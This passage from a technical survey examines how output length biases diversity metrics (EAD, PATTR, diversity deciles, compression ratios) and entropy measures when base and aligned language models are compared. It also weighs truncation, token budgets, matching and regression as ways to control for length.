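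Maas is also easy to misread, because lower values mean more diversity and base-10 logarithms give values 2.3 times as large as natural logarithms do. *Diverse, not Short* by Deshpande and colleagues marks lower values as more diverse in one table but describes higher values as a sign of quality or diversity in another.

### Expectation-Adjusted Distinct

Liu and colleagues introduced EAD for dialogue systems as a replacement for Distinct-n. EAD divides the number of different tokens by the number expected in a text of that size. Computing this expectation for real language is impractical because it requires the probability that each token never appears in the set, so they assumed that every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ is equally likely.

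One random draw misses a given token with probability $1-1/V$. All $C$ draws miss it with probability $(1-1/V)^C$, so it appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/V)^C$. Adding this up over the $V$ tokens gives the expected number of different tokens, and EAD is the actual number $t$ divided by it:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{t}{V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

Expanding the power shows what happens when the set is small compared with the vocabulary:

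$$V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^C\right] \approx C-\frac{C^2}{2V} = C\left(1-\frac{C}{2V}\right)$$

If $C$ is much smaller than $V$, the denominator is almost $C$ and EAD is almost the type-token ratio. With $V=50{,}000$ and $C=10{,}000$, the denominator is about 9,064, or 9% below $C$. Real text repeats words far more than uniform draws do. On the curve with $k=3$ and $b=0.7$, 10,000 words contain only about 1,900 different ones. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from common words, which a uniform distribution doesn't have.

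The table uses $V=50{,}000$. Its last column assumes $b=0.7$, for which doubling the length always lowers the plain ratio by 19%.

| Tokens in the set ($C$) | Denominator of EAD | EAD compared with Distinct-1 | Change in EAD when all outputs double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | +1% | −18% |
| 4,000 | 3,844 | +4% | −16% |
| 10,000 | 9,064 | +10% | −11% |
| 50,000 | 31,606 | +58% | +19% |

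For a per-prompt set of sixteen 200-token answers (3,200 tokens), EAD leaves nearly all of the length effect in place. For very large sets, the bias reverses and EAD favors longer outputs, because its denominator levels off at $V$ and the score then depends mainly on the number of distinct tokens. With $b=0.7$, the two biases cancel only when $C$ is around $0.68V$, or 34,000 tokens in this example.

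If a study pools outputs for hundreds of prompts to compute its across-prompt score, that score can therefore be overcorrected for length, while the same model's per-prompt score is barely corrected.

#### The evidence for EAD

In the previous section's length test, EAD stayed roughly level as sentences got longer, while Distinct-1 fell sharply. The result for artificial text was guaranteed, because the generator gave nearly every token the same probability, as EAD assumes. The result for film subtitles is better evidence, but each set held 2,000 sentences, so even ten tokens per sentence made 20,000 tokens, close to the point where the two effects cancel for a vocabulary of 30,522.

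Liu and colleagues then scored ten dialogue generation methods on the DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles datasets. Crowdworkers rated the diversity of 100 random groups of 15 responses from each method. The table gives the correlations between automatic scores and average human ratings across the ten methods.

| Correlation with human ratings | DailyDialog, Distinct-1 | DailyDialog, EAD | OpenSubtitles, Distinct-1 | OpenSubtitles, EAD |
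|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD did better on every measure, but with only ten methods, most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Raters were also instructed to judge whether a set was diverse for its length, since new words are harder to add to longer sentences. This made their ratings more likely to agree with a length-corrected score.

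One pair of methods shows the intended effect of the length correction. Both had a Distinct-1 of 2.35%, but their responses averaged 9.9 and 8.7 tokens. The method with longer responses had the higher EAD, at 5.23% to 4.80%, and raters also scored it higher, at 5.35 to 5.08 out of 10.

We can learn little from these results about per-prompt sets of language model outputs. Each method generated about 48,000 to 92,000 tokens on the test sets, so the EAD scores were two to three times the Distinct-1 scores. For a set of 3,200 tokens with the same vocabulary, EAD would be only 5% higher than Distinct-1.

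Liu and colleagues found that their own score, EAD, fell as Twitter texts got longer, probably because the platform's length limit leads people to pack more into short messages. They call it unfair to use EAD on such data to evaluate methods that write longer texts, and they advise plotting the score against length before relying on it. It makes sense to run the same check on language models by cutting each model's outputs to several lengths and seeing whether EAD stays level.

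#### Vocabulary size and longer sequences

The choice of $V$ can matter more than the original paper suggests. Liu and colleagues recommend a common value such as 30,522 and state that vocabulary size makes little difference above about 30,000. That holds for small sets, where EAD corrects very little. For 60,000 tokens, though, $V=30{,}522$ gives a score 82% higher than $V=128{,}000$, roughly the vocabulary size of Llama 3. A comparison needs to use the same $V$ for both models and report its value.

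For two-word sequences, the natural choice of vocabulary size is the number of possible pairs, $V^2$, and published work on base-aligned model collaboration uses $V^n$ for sequences of $n$ tokens. This removes almost all of the length correction. If $V$ is 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the correction lowers the denominator for a text of 10,000 pairs by 0.0002%, which changes a Distinct-2 of 0.600000 to an EAD-2 of 0.600001.

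Keeping $V$ at 50,000 for pairs gives a larger correction, but the denominator is then wrong because more than 50,000 different pairs are possible. A set with 40,000 different pairs out of 50,000 would score 1.27, above the intended maximum.

### The penalty-adjusted ratio

The penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) requires a target length $L_T$. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, add the distance from this target to the denominator:

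$$\text{PATTR} = \frac{t}{N+|N-L_T|}$$

For a text shorter than the target, the denominator is $L_T$, so the score rises with every new word. For a longer text, the denominator is $2N-L_T$, and the score falls faster than the plain ratio. The table shows PATTR for the vocabulary curve with $k=3$ and $b=0.7$.

| Length | Type-token ratio | PATTR, target of 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.61 | 0.31 |
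| 400 words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 800 words | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The vocabulary curve is the same in every row, but PATTR is highest at 400 words because that is the target length. In a comparison of base and aligned models, PATTR would score the model whose usual output length is closer to the target higher.

To test the score, Deshpande and colleagues had seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families write video scripts totaling more than 20 million words. Each model received 12,000 prompts combining 120 topics, 10 styles and 10 sets of formatting instructions, and sampled at a temperature of 1. Changing only the number of instructions moved Llama 3.1 8B's average script length between about 200 and 400 words.

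They then compared ten scripts at a time that shared a topic and formatting instructions but differed in style. For each score, they recorded how often the top-ranked script was among the shortest quarter. If length had no influence, this would happen about 25% to 30% of the time.

| Score | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, first 128 words | 67% | 37% | 44% |
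| MATTR, window of 32 | 38% | 20% | 43% |
| PATTR, target of 200 | 29% | 65% | 90% |
| PATTR, target of 400 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 21% |
| PATTR, target of 600 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

The low rates in the last rows show a bias toward length, because a rate near zero means that short scripts almost never win. Deshpande and colleagues nevertheless present these rates as a solution to length bias. MATTR comes closest to a neutral result overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with 275 and 0.91 with 400. Tuning the target can therefore remove the correlation, but the right target depends on the model, and scores computed with different targets aren't comparable.

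PATTR is more useful for picking training examples of a required length. From each model's 12,000 scripts, Deshpande and colleagues selected the ten that each score ranked highest and measured how much they overlapped. PATTR's selections overlapped less than MATTR's or the compression ratio's in 14 of 16 settings. When they selected only from scripts of 350 to 450 words, however, a sum of distinct-sequence ratios was almost the same for PATTR (3.65) and MATTR (3.66). Most of PATTR's advantage therefore probably comes from controlling length.

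In the same experiment, MATTR had no minimum length, and its ten top-scoring scripts from Llama 3.1 8B were probably only a few words long. With targets of 100, 275 and 400 words, PATTR's top ten were on average 94, 275 and 412 words longer than MATTR's, and PATTR favors texts close to its target. When a text is shorter than the window, MATTR equals the plain type-token ratio, so a five-word output with no repeated words gets a perfect score. Such short texts would also explain why MATTR's windows of 32, 128 and 512 words gave nearly identical results.

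### Diversity deciles

In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande and colleagues compare each text only with others of the same length. They collected 800,000 short stories from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and grouped them by word count. Within each group, they found the thresholds that divide the stories into ten equal parts by a chosen score, such as the type-token ratio or MTLD. A new story gets the number of the part it falls into, from 0 to 9. For example, a 120-word story that scores higher than 75% of the 120-word reference stories gets a 7.

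The change in diversity decile is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta DD = \overline{DD}_{\text{after}}-\overline{DD}_{\text{before}}$$

This method needs no formula for vocabulary growth, because the reference stories show how the score changes with length. But it assumes that the reference stories resemble the texts under study. They were about five sentences long and came from two already aligned models, and half of the stories answered a prompt that demanded something more creative. The pool would contain nothing comparable to the output of a pretrained model that runs on for 1,000 words. Deciles also can't separate two models that both exceed 90% of the reference stories, since both get a 9. And because the decile describes one story at a time, it can't detect whether a model keeps repeating the same story.

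A lower Maas score means more diverse text. On OLMo 2 7B, the change in decile was positive for most lexical scores but slightly negative for Maas, which the paper treats as an exception. If the deciles used raw Maas values, that negative change was a small gain in diversity.

### Length bias in preference training

Deshpande and colleagues developed the decile to evaluate a training method that increases diversity. They asked a model for a short story containing three given words, then asked it to write a completely different one with the same number of words and a new kind of opening. Phrases such as "In the" or "As a" appeared in nearly 16,000 of the 20,000 stories in a pilot, and about a quarter of those phrases came at the start. They used the second story as the preferred answer for training if it scored higher than the first on both entropy and quality and the two lengths differed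 by at most five words.

The length rule was necessary because both the entropy score, which measures how unpredictable a story's tokens are, and the quality score correlated negatively with word count on these stories. The quality score did so even though it came from ArmoRM, a reward model designed to remove any correlation with length so that it doesn't reward wordiness. A comparison that keeps only outputs above a quality threshold could therefore discard long outputs more often, even if they are equally good.

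The table compares this training with diverse preference optimization (DivPO), whose preferred stories were 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Each cell gives the mean story length, then the sum of Distinct-1 to Distinct-4.

| Model | Before | After DivPO | After length-controlled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123 words, 2.86 | 111 words, 2.93 | 139 words, 2.96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 74 words, 3.13 | 62 words, 3.17 | 84 words, 3.16 |
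| OLMo 2 13B | 86 words, 3.08 | 72 words, 3.08 | 101 words, 3.11 |

Although the pairs were of equal length, the stories grew by 13% to 17%. This growth makes the diversity gains more convincing, because longer stories should lower the ratios, but the ratios rose. The gains from DivPO are harder to interpret because its stories became shorter. Four human judges also chose the length-controlled model's stories as more diverse than the original model's in 50% to 72% of comparisons, though the stories' greater length may have influenced them.

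### Choosing an index

The choice depends on how long the texts are and on whether the question concerns wording within an output or differences between outputs.

| Text to score | Suitable index | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs under 42 tokens | None of these indices; plain ratios at equal length | HD-D cannot draw its usual sample, and MTLD is unstable |
| Single outputs of 42 to 100 tokens | HD-D, or MATTR with a short window | The window must fit inside the shortest output |
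| Single outputs over 100 tokens | MATTR or MTLD | The same settings for both models; repeat with a second window or threshold |
| Joined outputs, up to about 10,000 tokens | HD-D, or Distinct-n on equal numbers of tokens | EAD corrects too little |
| Joined outputs, tens of thousands of tokens | EAD on single tokens | The same $V$ for both models, and a check that the score stays level with length |
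| Outputs with a required length | PATTR | The same target for both models |
| Many outputs from one narrow task | Diversity decile | Enough reference texts at every length that either model produces |

Maas has no strict minimum length, but it assumes a particular curve for vocabulary growth, so it is a poor choice when two models write at very different lengths. For per-prompt sets of a few thousand tokens, none of these formulas is a substitute for comparing equal amounts of text from each model.

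## Controlling length by truncation, token budgets and matching

The simplest way to equalize length is to cut every output at the same point. An experimenter can also draw the same number of tokens from each model, ask for a set length in the prompt, compare only outputs of similar length, or estimate the effect of length with a regression and subtract it. These methods are listed roughly from least to most work. Cutting takes a line of code, while matching and regression can require many more outputs.

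If one model writes longer answers than the other, no method of controlling length can give both models the same number of outputs and the same amount of text while keeping the answers complete and typical.

### Cutting outputs to a common length

Truncation keeps only the first part of every output. The cutoff can be a fixed number of words or the length of the shortest output for each prompt.

Truncating outputs at a fixed length equalizes their lengths only if few are shorter than the limit. Guo and colleagues, who trained a small model repeatedly on its own output, cut news summaries at 20 words, scientific abstracts at 50 and stories at 150. The cut summaries averaged 18.2 words in the first round of training and 19.7 in the sixth. With a vocabulary growth exponent of $b=0.7$, that 8% difference would lower the type-token ratio by about 2%. The ratio fell by 39%, so the difference in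 length explains little of the decline.

A diversity score computed on truncated outputs measures only how they begin. Truncation exaggerates an aligned model's sameness if its answers all start with the same polite phrase and then vary, but hides repetition if its stories all end the same way. Truncating to the length of the shortest output is even riskier with base models, because a single ten-word reply means cutting every answer to the same prompt down to ten words.

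### How truncation changed the ranking of news summaries

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports scores before and after truncation for 500 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset. Six instruction-tuned models wrote one summary of each article, so the scores measure across-prompt diversity. The researchers then cut every text for an article to the length of the shortest one from any source. A higher compression ratio means less diversity.

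| Source | Mean length before the cut (words) | Compression ratio before | Compression ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 |
| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 |
| Human summary | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 2.320 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 2.960 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 2.288 |
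| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.453 | 2.288 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 |

StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, had the worst ratio before truncation, and Llama-2 had the second worst among the models, but the two switched places after truncation.

Llama-2 is the only source whose ratio rose, which is odd because gzip usually finds fewer matches in a shorter file. A rise is possible if outputs share stock openings, since these make up more of the text after truncation and lie closer together in the file. Controlling for length also raised the ratio for three of the paper's five collections of training instructions. But on XSUM, a second news dataset where the cuts were shorter, Llama-2's ratio fell from 2.634 to 2.345, so the figure of 2.960 may be a misprint. Llama-2 and StableLM also change places on the compression ratio for part-of-speech sequences, so the reversal doesn't depend on that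 figure alone. StableLM scored worse before truncation (5.940 against 5.684 for Llama-2), and Llama-2 scored worse after it (5.627 against 5.537).

Before truncation, full human-written articles had a worse ratio than five of the six models, but afterward all three human sources had better ratios than every model. Truncation also eliminated GPT-4's lead over StableBeluga and FlanT5.

Sometimes untruncated scores are enough to rule out length as the cause of a poor diversity score. On XSUM, FlanT5 wrote the shortest summaries, at 21 words, yet its compression ratio was worse than those of four models that wrote three to five times as much. Its shorter summaries should have given it a better ratio. After truncation, FlanT5 had the worst ratio of all the models.

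The researchers call truncation a "crude means" of controlling length. They object that adding a new model can change the shortest length, which means rescoring all the other models, whose outputs may not be available. Truncation also hides repetition toward the end of longer texts. Their rule is to report text length beside every diversity score, because scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

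### Drawing a fixed number of tokens

A token budget fixes the total length of the pooled outputs, not the length of each one. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared generated conversations with recorded ones. They drew ten random samples of 20,000 tokens from each collection, computed the type-token ratio of each sample and averaged the results. Repeated draws matter because a single random sample can be unusually varied or repetitive, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns.

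The budget can't exceed the size of the smallest source. Bunzeck and Padovani tried to match their collections at about 940,000 words each, but the classroom recordings fell short.

A token budget keeps every output whole except the last one in each sample, but it gives the models different numbers of outputs. Suppose two models choose among the same ten plot ideas with equal probability, and one writes 100 tokens per plot while the other writes 400. A budget of 2,000 tokens holds 20 plots from the first model and 5 from the second. On average, the first sample contains 8.8 different ideas and the second 4.1, although the models' choices are equally varied. Budgets are therefore better for comparing vocabulary than for comparing ideas. Even for vocabulary, a sample drawn across prompts covers more subjects when the outputs are short, which raises the ratio.

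### Asking for a set length

Adding "Write about 200 words" to the prompt produces complete outputs of similar length, but it requires generating new outputs and changes the task. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. A model asked to name an African capital in 200 words has to pad its answer, so the diversity score partly measures the padding.

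Models also follow such requests only approximately. When Deshpande and colleagues asked for a second story with the same number of words as the first, the mean difference was less than one word but the standard deviation was 11 words, so the request controlled average length much better than the length of individual stories.

Base models may ignore an instruction about length, but examples in the prompt can work better. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports that the Llama 2 base model averaged 37 words per answer on questions about controversial topics, and 203 when the prompt included three sample questions with answers. The average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.23. The aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, averaged 412 words with an overlap of 0.36. The examples also showed the base model how an assistant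 writes, so length may not be the only reason the overlap rose.

### Comparing outputs of similar length

To match by length, the experimenter pairs base outputs with aligned outputs of nearly the same length for the same prompt and discards any left unpaired. The experimenter then scores equal numbers of complete outputs from both models.

Deshpande and colleagues allowed the stories in each pair to differ in length by up to five words because very few pairs matched exactly.

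Matching works poorly when two models rarely write answers of the same length. With averages of 37 words for the base model and 412 for the aligned model, most matches would probably pair an unusually long base answer with an unusually short aligned one. The long base answers might be repetitive, and the short aligned ones might be refusals. The comparison would then be based on outputs that neither model usually produces.

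Sorting outputs into broad length groups and averaging the results has a similar weakness. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the estimates become unstable when a group contains few outputs.

### Length as a covariate

A regression uses all the outputs and estimates what the difference would be at equal length. Dubois and colleagues applied this idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a tested model or a baseline gave the better answer to each of 805 instructions. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. They modeled the probability that tested model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

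$$\text{logistic}\left[\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right].$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general quality, and the last term represents the difficulty of the instruction and how strongly that difficulty affects each model. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. Setting the middle term to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length.

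When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted for concise or detailed answers, its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment doesn't completely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, changing the requested length still moved a model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

A similar regression for diversity could use the score $D_{mx}$ of model $m$ on prompt $x$:

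$$\log D_{mx}=\alpha_x+\beta A_m+\gamma\log L_{mx}+\varepsilon_{mx}$$

Here $A_m$ is 1 for the aligned model and 0 for the base model, $L_{mx}$ is the mean output length, $\alpha_x$ is the prompt's level of diversity and $\varepsilon_{mx}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between the models at equal length. Logarithms suit the type-token ratio because under Heaps' law its logarithm is linear in $\log L$, with slope $b-1$.

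This regression assumes that length affects both models equally. If the effect differs, the regression needs a separate length slope for each model, and the difference between the models then depends on the length at which the experimenter compares them. Cheng and colleagues used a similar regression to control for length when they related token uncertainty to differences in meaning.

Regression also requires the models' answer lengths to overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether its models produce answers across the necessary range of lengths. If no base answer exceeds 100 words and no aligned answer is shorter than 300, the regression has to extrapolate for both models to compare them at 200 words. The paper suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap.

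Adjusting for length by regression can also inflate the scores of failed outputs. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only some of the good ones intact. The altered set had a win rate of 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after, because the regression attributed the poor results to length. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. The same error could inflate the score of a base model that stops after one useless sentence.

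### Practical traps

A generation limit also truncates outputs, and it can affect base and aligned models unequally. The 4,000-token limit in Cheng and colleagues' tests cut off mostly base outputs. A lower limit can reverse the imbalance by cutting off long aligned answers. Studies should report the share of outputs that reach the limit alongside the mean length for each model.

Embedding models can also truncate outputs. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) used an embedding model that reads at most 384 tokens, which cut off 42% of Llama's answers and 46% of Gemma's but only 6% of Qwen's. Karouzos and colleagues used the same embedding model on outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. Unless they raised its limit, their embedding distances for long stories reflect only the openings, while their lexical scores cover the whole text.

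Base models often have no natural stopping point, so the experimenter must decide where an answer ends. A rule such as "stop at the next question" can keep unrelated text out of the score, but it also determines the length of the base model's output. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found that base models asked for a story often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. The researchers therefore started each output with the first 20 tokens of a human story, used 50 different openings per prompt and stopped generation at 500 tokens. This kept the models on task, but the openings themselves added variety, because even a model that always tells the same story would begin it from 50 different openings.

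Researchers must remove reasoning text before measuring or truncating answers. Otherwise, truncating at 200 words could leave only reasoning. If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, it gives no final answer, and a script that looks for the marker that ends the reasoning may treat the unfinished reasoning as the answer.

Tokenizer differences matter most when models come from different families. If one tokenizer averages 0.75 words per token and another 0.65, cutting outputs at 500 tokens leaves 375 words from one model and 325 from the other. Counting words avoids this mismatch. So does using one shared tokenizer, as Peeperkorn and colleagues did to cut their story openings.

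### Whether to remove length at all

Post-training changes length, and length can change diversity. When it does, adjusting for length removes part of post-training's effect on diversity. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. One variable has a total effect of 0.48 on another, of which 0.35 is direct and $0.2\times0.65=0.13$ passes through a third variable. Controlling for the third variable leaves only the direct effect of 0.35. If these were the effects of post-training on diversity, with length as the third variable, the adjustment would hide 27% of the total.

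The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that the treatment has changed "almost always a bad idea". Doing so removes part of the effect and can also create false differences. For example, if outputs are matched at 400 words, the base model's may mostly be stories, while the aligned model writes that much about anything, so the comparison would partly be between stories and advice.

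Lake and colleagues provide evidence that extra length can add real variety. On yes-or-no questions about controversial topics, most Llama 2 base answers took one side, while Llama 2 Chat's longer answers usually presented both. They describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers vary as the views of a given population do, and Overton-pluralistic if a single response covers the range of reasonable answers. Cutting Llama 2 Chat's answers to 37 words would probably remove much of that range.

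Lake and colleagues also found that base answers containing content missing from the aligned answer tended to be unhelpful. One of their two measures of missing content is weak evidence because it depends on length. It divides the number of different words two answers share by the total number of different words across the two, so a base answer with 30 different words, all of which appear in an aligned answer with 200, scores only 0.15. Their other measure, GPT-4's rating of whether the aligned answer covers the base answer, avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

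The reason to control for length is that some scores change with it even when the model's choices do not. The textbook's warning assumes that the outcome is measured properly. But a type-token ratio can fall because the model names the same city in a longer sentence. That fall does not reflect a loss of variety, so correcting for it removes a measurement error. However, truncation, matching and regression also remove any real effect of length.

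The effect to measure depends on how people will use the outputs. A long response that covers several views may replace several short ones for someone who wants a balanced answer to one question, but it does not help someone who needs different plots or wants to vote among many solutions. Ahmed and Elafifi found that voting among up to 64 answers raised accuracy on math problems by 10 to 29 percentage points. On open-ended prompts, where nearly all the answers they examined had the same meaning, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale.

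A comparison of default behavior should therefore keep natural lengths and use a score that is independent of length by construction, such as a count of distinct clusters. A comparison of vocabulary needs equal amounts of text. For embedding distances, where the arithmetic effect of length is hard to separate from real variety, it is best to compute the score at both natural and equal lengths. If the aligned model is less varied in both cases, the conclusion doesn't depend on how length is handled. If the gap appears only at natural length, it is unclear whether the model's ideas have narrowed or its answers have just grown longer.

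## Entropy per token and entropy per response

The scores in the previous sections compare finished texts. An experimenter with access to a model's next-token probabilities can instead calculate entropy, which measures how uncertain the choice of each token was. This avoids word counts and embeddings, but length still matters because entropy can be reported as an average per token or as a total for the whole response. The two figures can rank a base model and its aligned version in opposite orders.

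### From one token to a whole response

If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at step $t$, the entropy of that step is

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of choices. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats, the same as about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

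Cheng and colleagues add up the entropies of all the steps in an output, including the uncertainty about whether to stop, and average the sums over many outputs. They call the result canopy entropy, because the finished responses are the leaves of their generation tree. For a given prompt, it equals the entropy of the complete response. If $N$ is the response's length and $Y$ its text,

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big] = H(N, Y) = H(N) + H(Y \mid N).$$

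The chain rule splits total entropy into the entropy of the length and the entropy of the content given the length. The first term is usually small. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it can't exceed $\ln 4000 \approx 8.3$ nats, while a typical story has a total of several hundred. Length therefore matters mainly because a longer output has more tokens whose entropies are added up.

Per-token measures divide by length. The entropy rate of outputs with $n$ tokens is $r_n = H(Y \mid N=n)/n$. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the name branching factor for the exponential of the average entropy rate. It is the number of branches at each node of a perfectly regular tree that has the same depth and the same effective number of outputs. Generation perplexity, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, divides the average total by the average length instead:

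$$\text{BF} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[r_N]\big), \qquad \text{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{CE}}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\right).$$

The branching factor gives every output equal weight, while generation perplexity gives every token equal weight. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes two kinds of essay equally often. Short essays have 2 words, each chosen from 100 options, and long essays have 10 words, each chosen from 2 options. The branching factor is about 14, but generation perplexity is only about 4, because most of the words are in the long essays.

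### How a narrower model can have the larger total

Suppose model A always writes 10 tokens and has 8 equally likely choices at each step. Model B has only 2 such choices at each step but writes either 30 or 50 tokens, with equal probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 8 | 2 |
| Entropy of the length | 0 | 0.7 nats |
| Entropy of the content given the length | 20.8 nats | 27.7 nats |
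| Total entropy | 20.8 nats | 28.4 nats |
| Generation perplexity | 8 | 2.04 |

Model A has three times the entropy per token, but model B's mean output length is four times as long, so model B has higher total entropy. In general, total entropy is the mean length multiplied by the logarithm of generation perplexity. Total entropy rises after post-training if mean length grows by a larger factor than entropy per token shrinks.

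### The drop in branching factor

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factors of base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The base models' factors were typically two to five times as high as the aligned models'. At the start of an output, they could differ by as much as tenfold, from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in an aligned one.

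These measurements have to use each model's own outputs, because an aligned model's entropy depends heavily on the text it is given. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the aligned Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. Scoring both models on the same reference text would miss most of the drop in entropy that appears on the aligned model's own answers.

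The ratio between a base model and its aligned version is also safer than a comparison between model families, which may use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens spreads the same total entropy over fewer steps, which raises the branching factor. Yang and colleagues give the same warning but say the effect runs in the opposite direction.

The branching factor still depends on output length, even though its calculation divides by length. In both base and aligned models, it usually fell as an output went on. When Yang and colleagues replaced an output's opening with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. The average for a model that writes longer answers therefore includes more late, predictable tokens. Length can't explain the whole gap between base and aligned models, since the gap was already there at the first tokens.

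In one set of published checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor on a story task from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a reinforcement learning method called PPO then lowered it to about 2.17. SFT doesn't always cause the larger drop. In the 13B version of OLMo 2, DPO lowered the branching factor by 25.6% and SFT by 14.9%.

The branching factor and text-based scores aren't interchangeable. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor's correlation with Distinct-n was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task.

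### Twelve comparisons of base and tuned models

Cheng and colleagues measured both per-token and total entropy in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used four tasks with 100 prompts each and drew 100 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1. At each step, they kept only the 100 most likely tokens (top-k sampling with $k=100$). The story task apparently also includes requests for creative solutions to everyday problems, such as one about an overworked student.

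| Task | Model | Branching factor, base → tuned | Change | Total entropy in nats, base → tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3 | 1.23 → 1.16 | −6% | 56 → 41 | −27% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 5.31 → 1.51 | −72% | 458 → 108 | −76% |
| | Gemma 3 | 4.98 → 1.15 | −77% | 487 → 57 | −88% |
| Coding | Qwen3 | 2.08 → 1.21 | −42% | 207 → 81 | −61% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 4.96 → 1.27 | −74% | 326 → 126 | −61% |
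| | Gemma 3 | 3.24 → 1.04 | −68% | 492 → 16 | −97% |
| Sentence completion | Qwen3 | 4.20 → 1.55 | −63% | 826 → 112 | −87% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 7.80 → 2.53 | −68% | 969 → 188 | −81% |
| | Gemma 3 | 9.49 → 1.71 | −82% | 1,084 → 513 | −53% |
| Stories | Qwen3 | 4.03 → 2.11 | −48% | 445 → 454 | +2% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 8.24 → 3.07 | −63% | 1,320 → 471 | −64% |
| | Gemma 3 | 8.68 → 2.16 | −75% | 692 → 892 | +29% |

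Branching factor and generation perplexity fell in all twelve comparisons. On mathematics and coding, total entropy fell too, which makes sense for tasks with few correct answers. On stories, Gemma's total entropy rose by 29% (standard error 8 percentage points), and Qwen's was roughly unchanged.

Output length accounts for these exceptions. Dividing each total by the logarithm of generation perplexity gives the mean output length. Gemma's mean length grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens and Qwen's from about 350 to 550, while Llama's fell from about 660 to 440. Gemma's entropy per token fell by 62%, but its outputs became 3.4 times as long.

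Cheng and colleagues attribute the higher totals partly to greater uncertainty about when to stop. This uncertainty can't explain much of Gemma's 200-nat increase, because the length term is at most 8.3 nats and lengths vary less after tuning.

They also measured the correlation between length and entropy rate among outputs for the same prompt. Tuning raised this correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons, for example from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen on coding. They conclude that long outputs become redundant in base models but stay informative in tuned models. The claim about base models is plausible, since they sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The claim about tuned models is less certain, because unpredictable wording has high entropy even if it tells the reader nothing new, and because these models' correlations on stories were close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.16.

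### Entropy rate and differences in meaning

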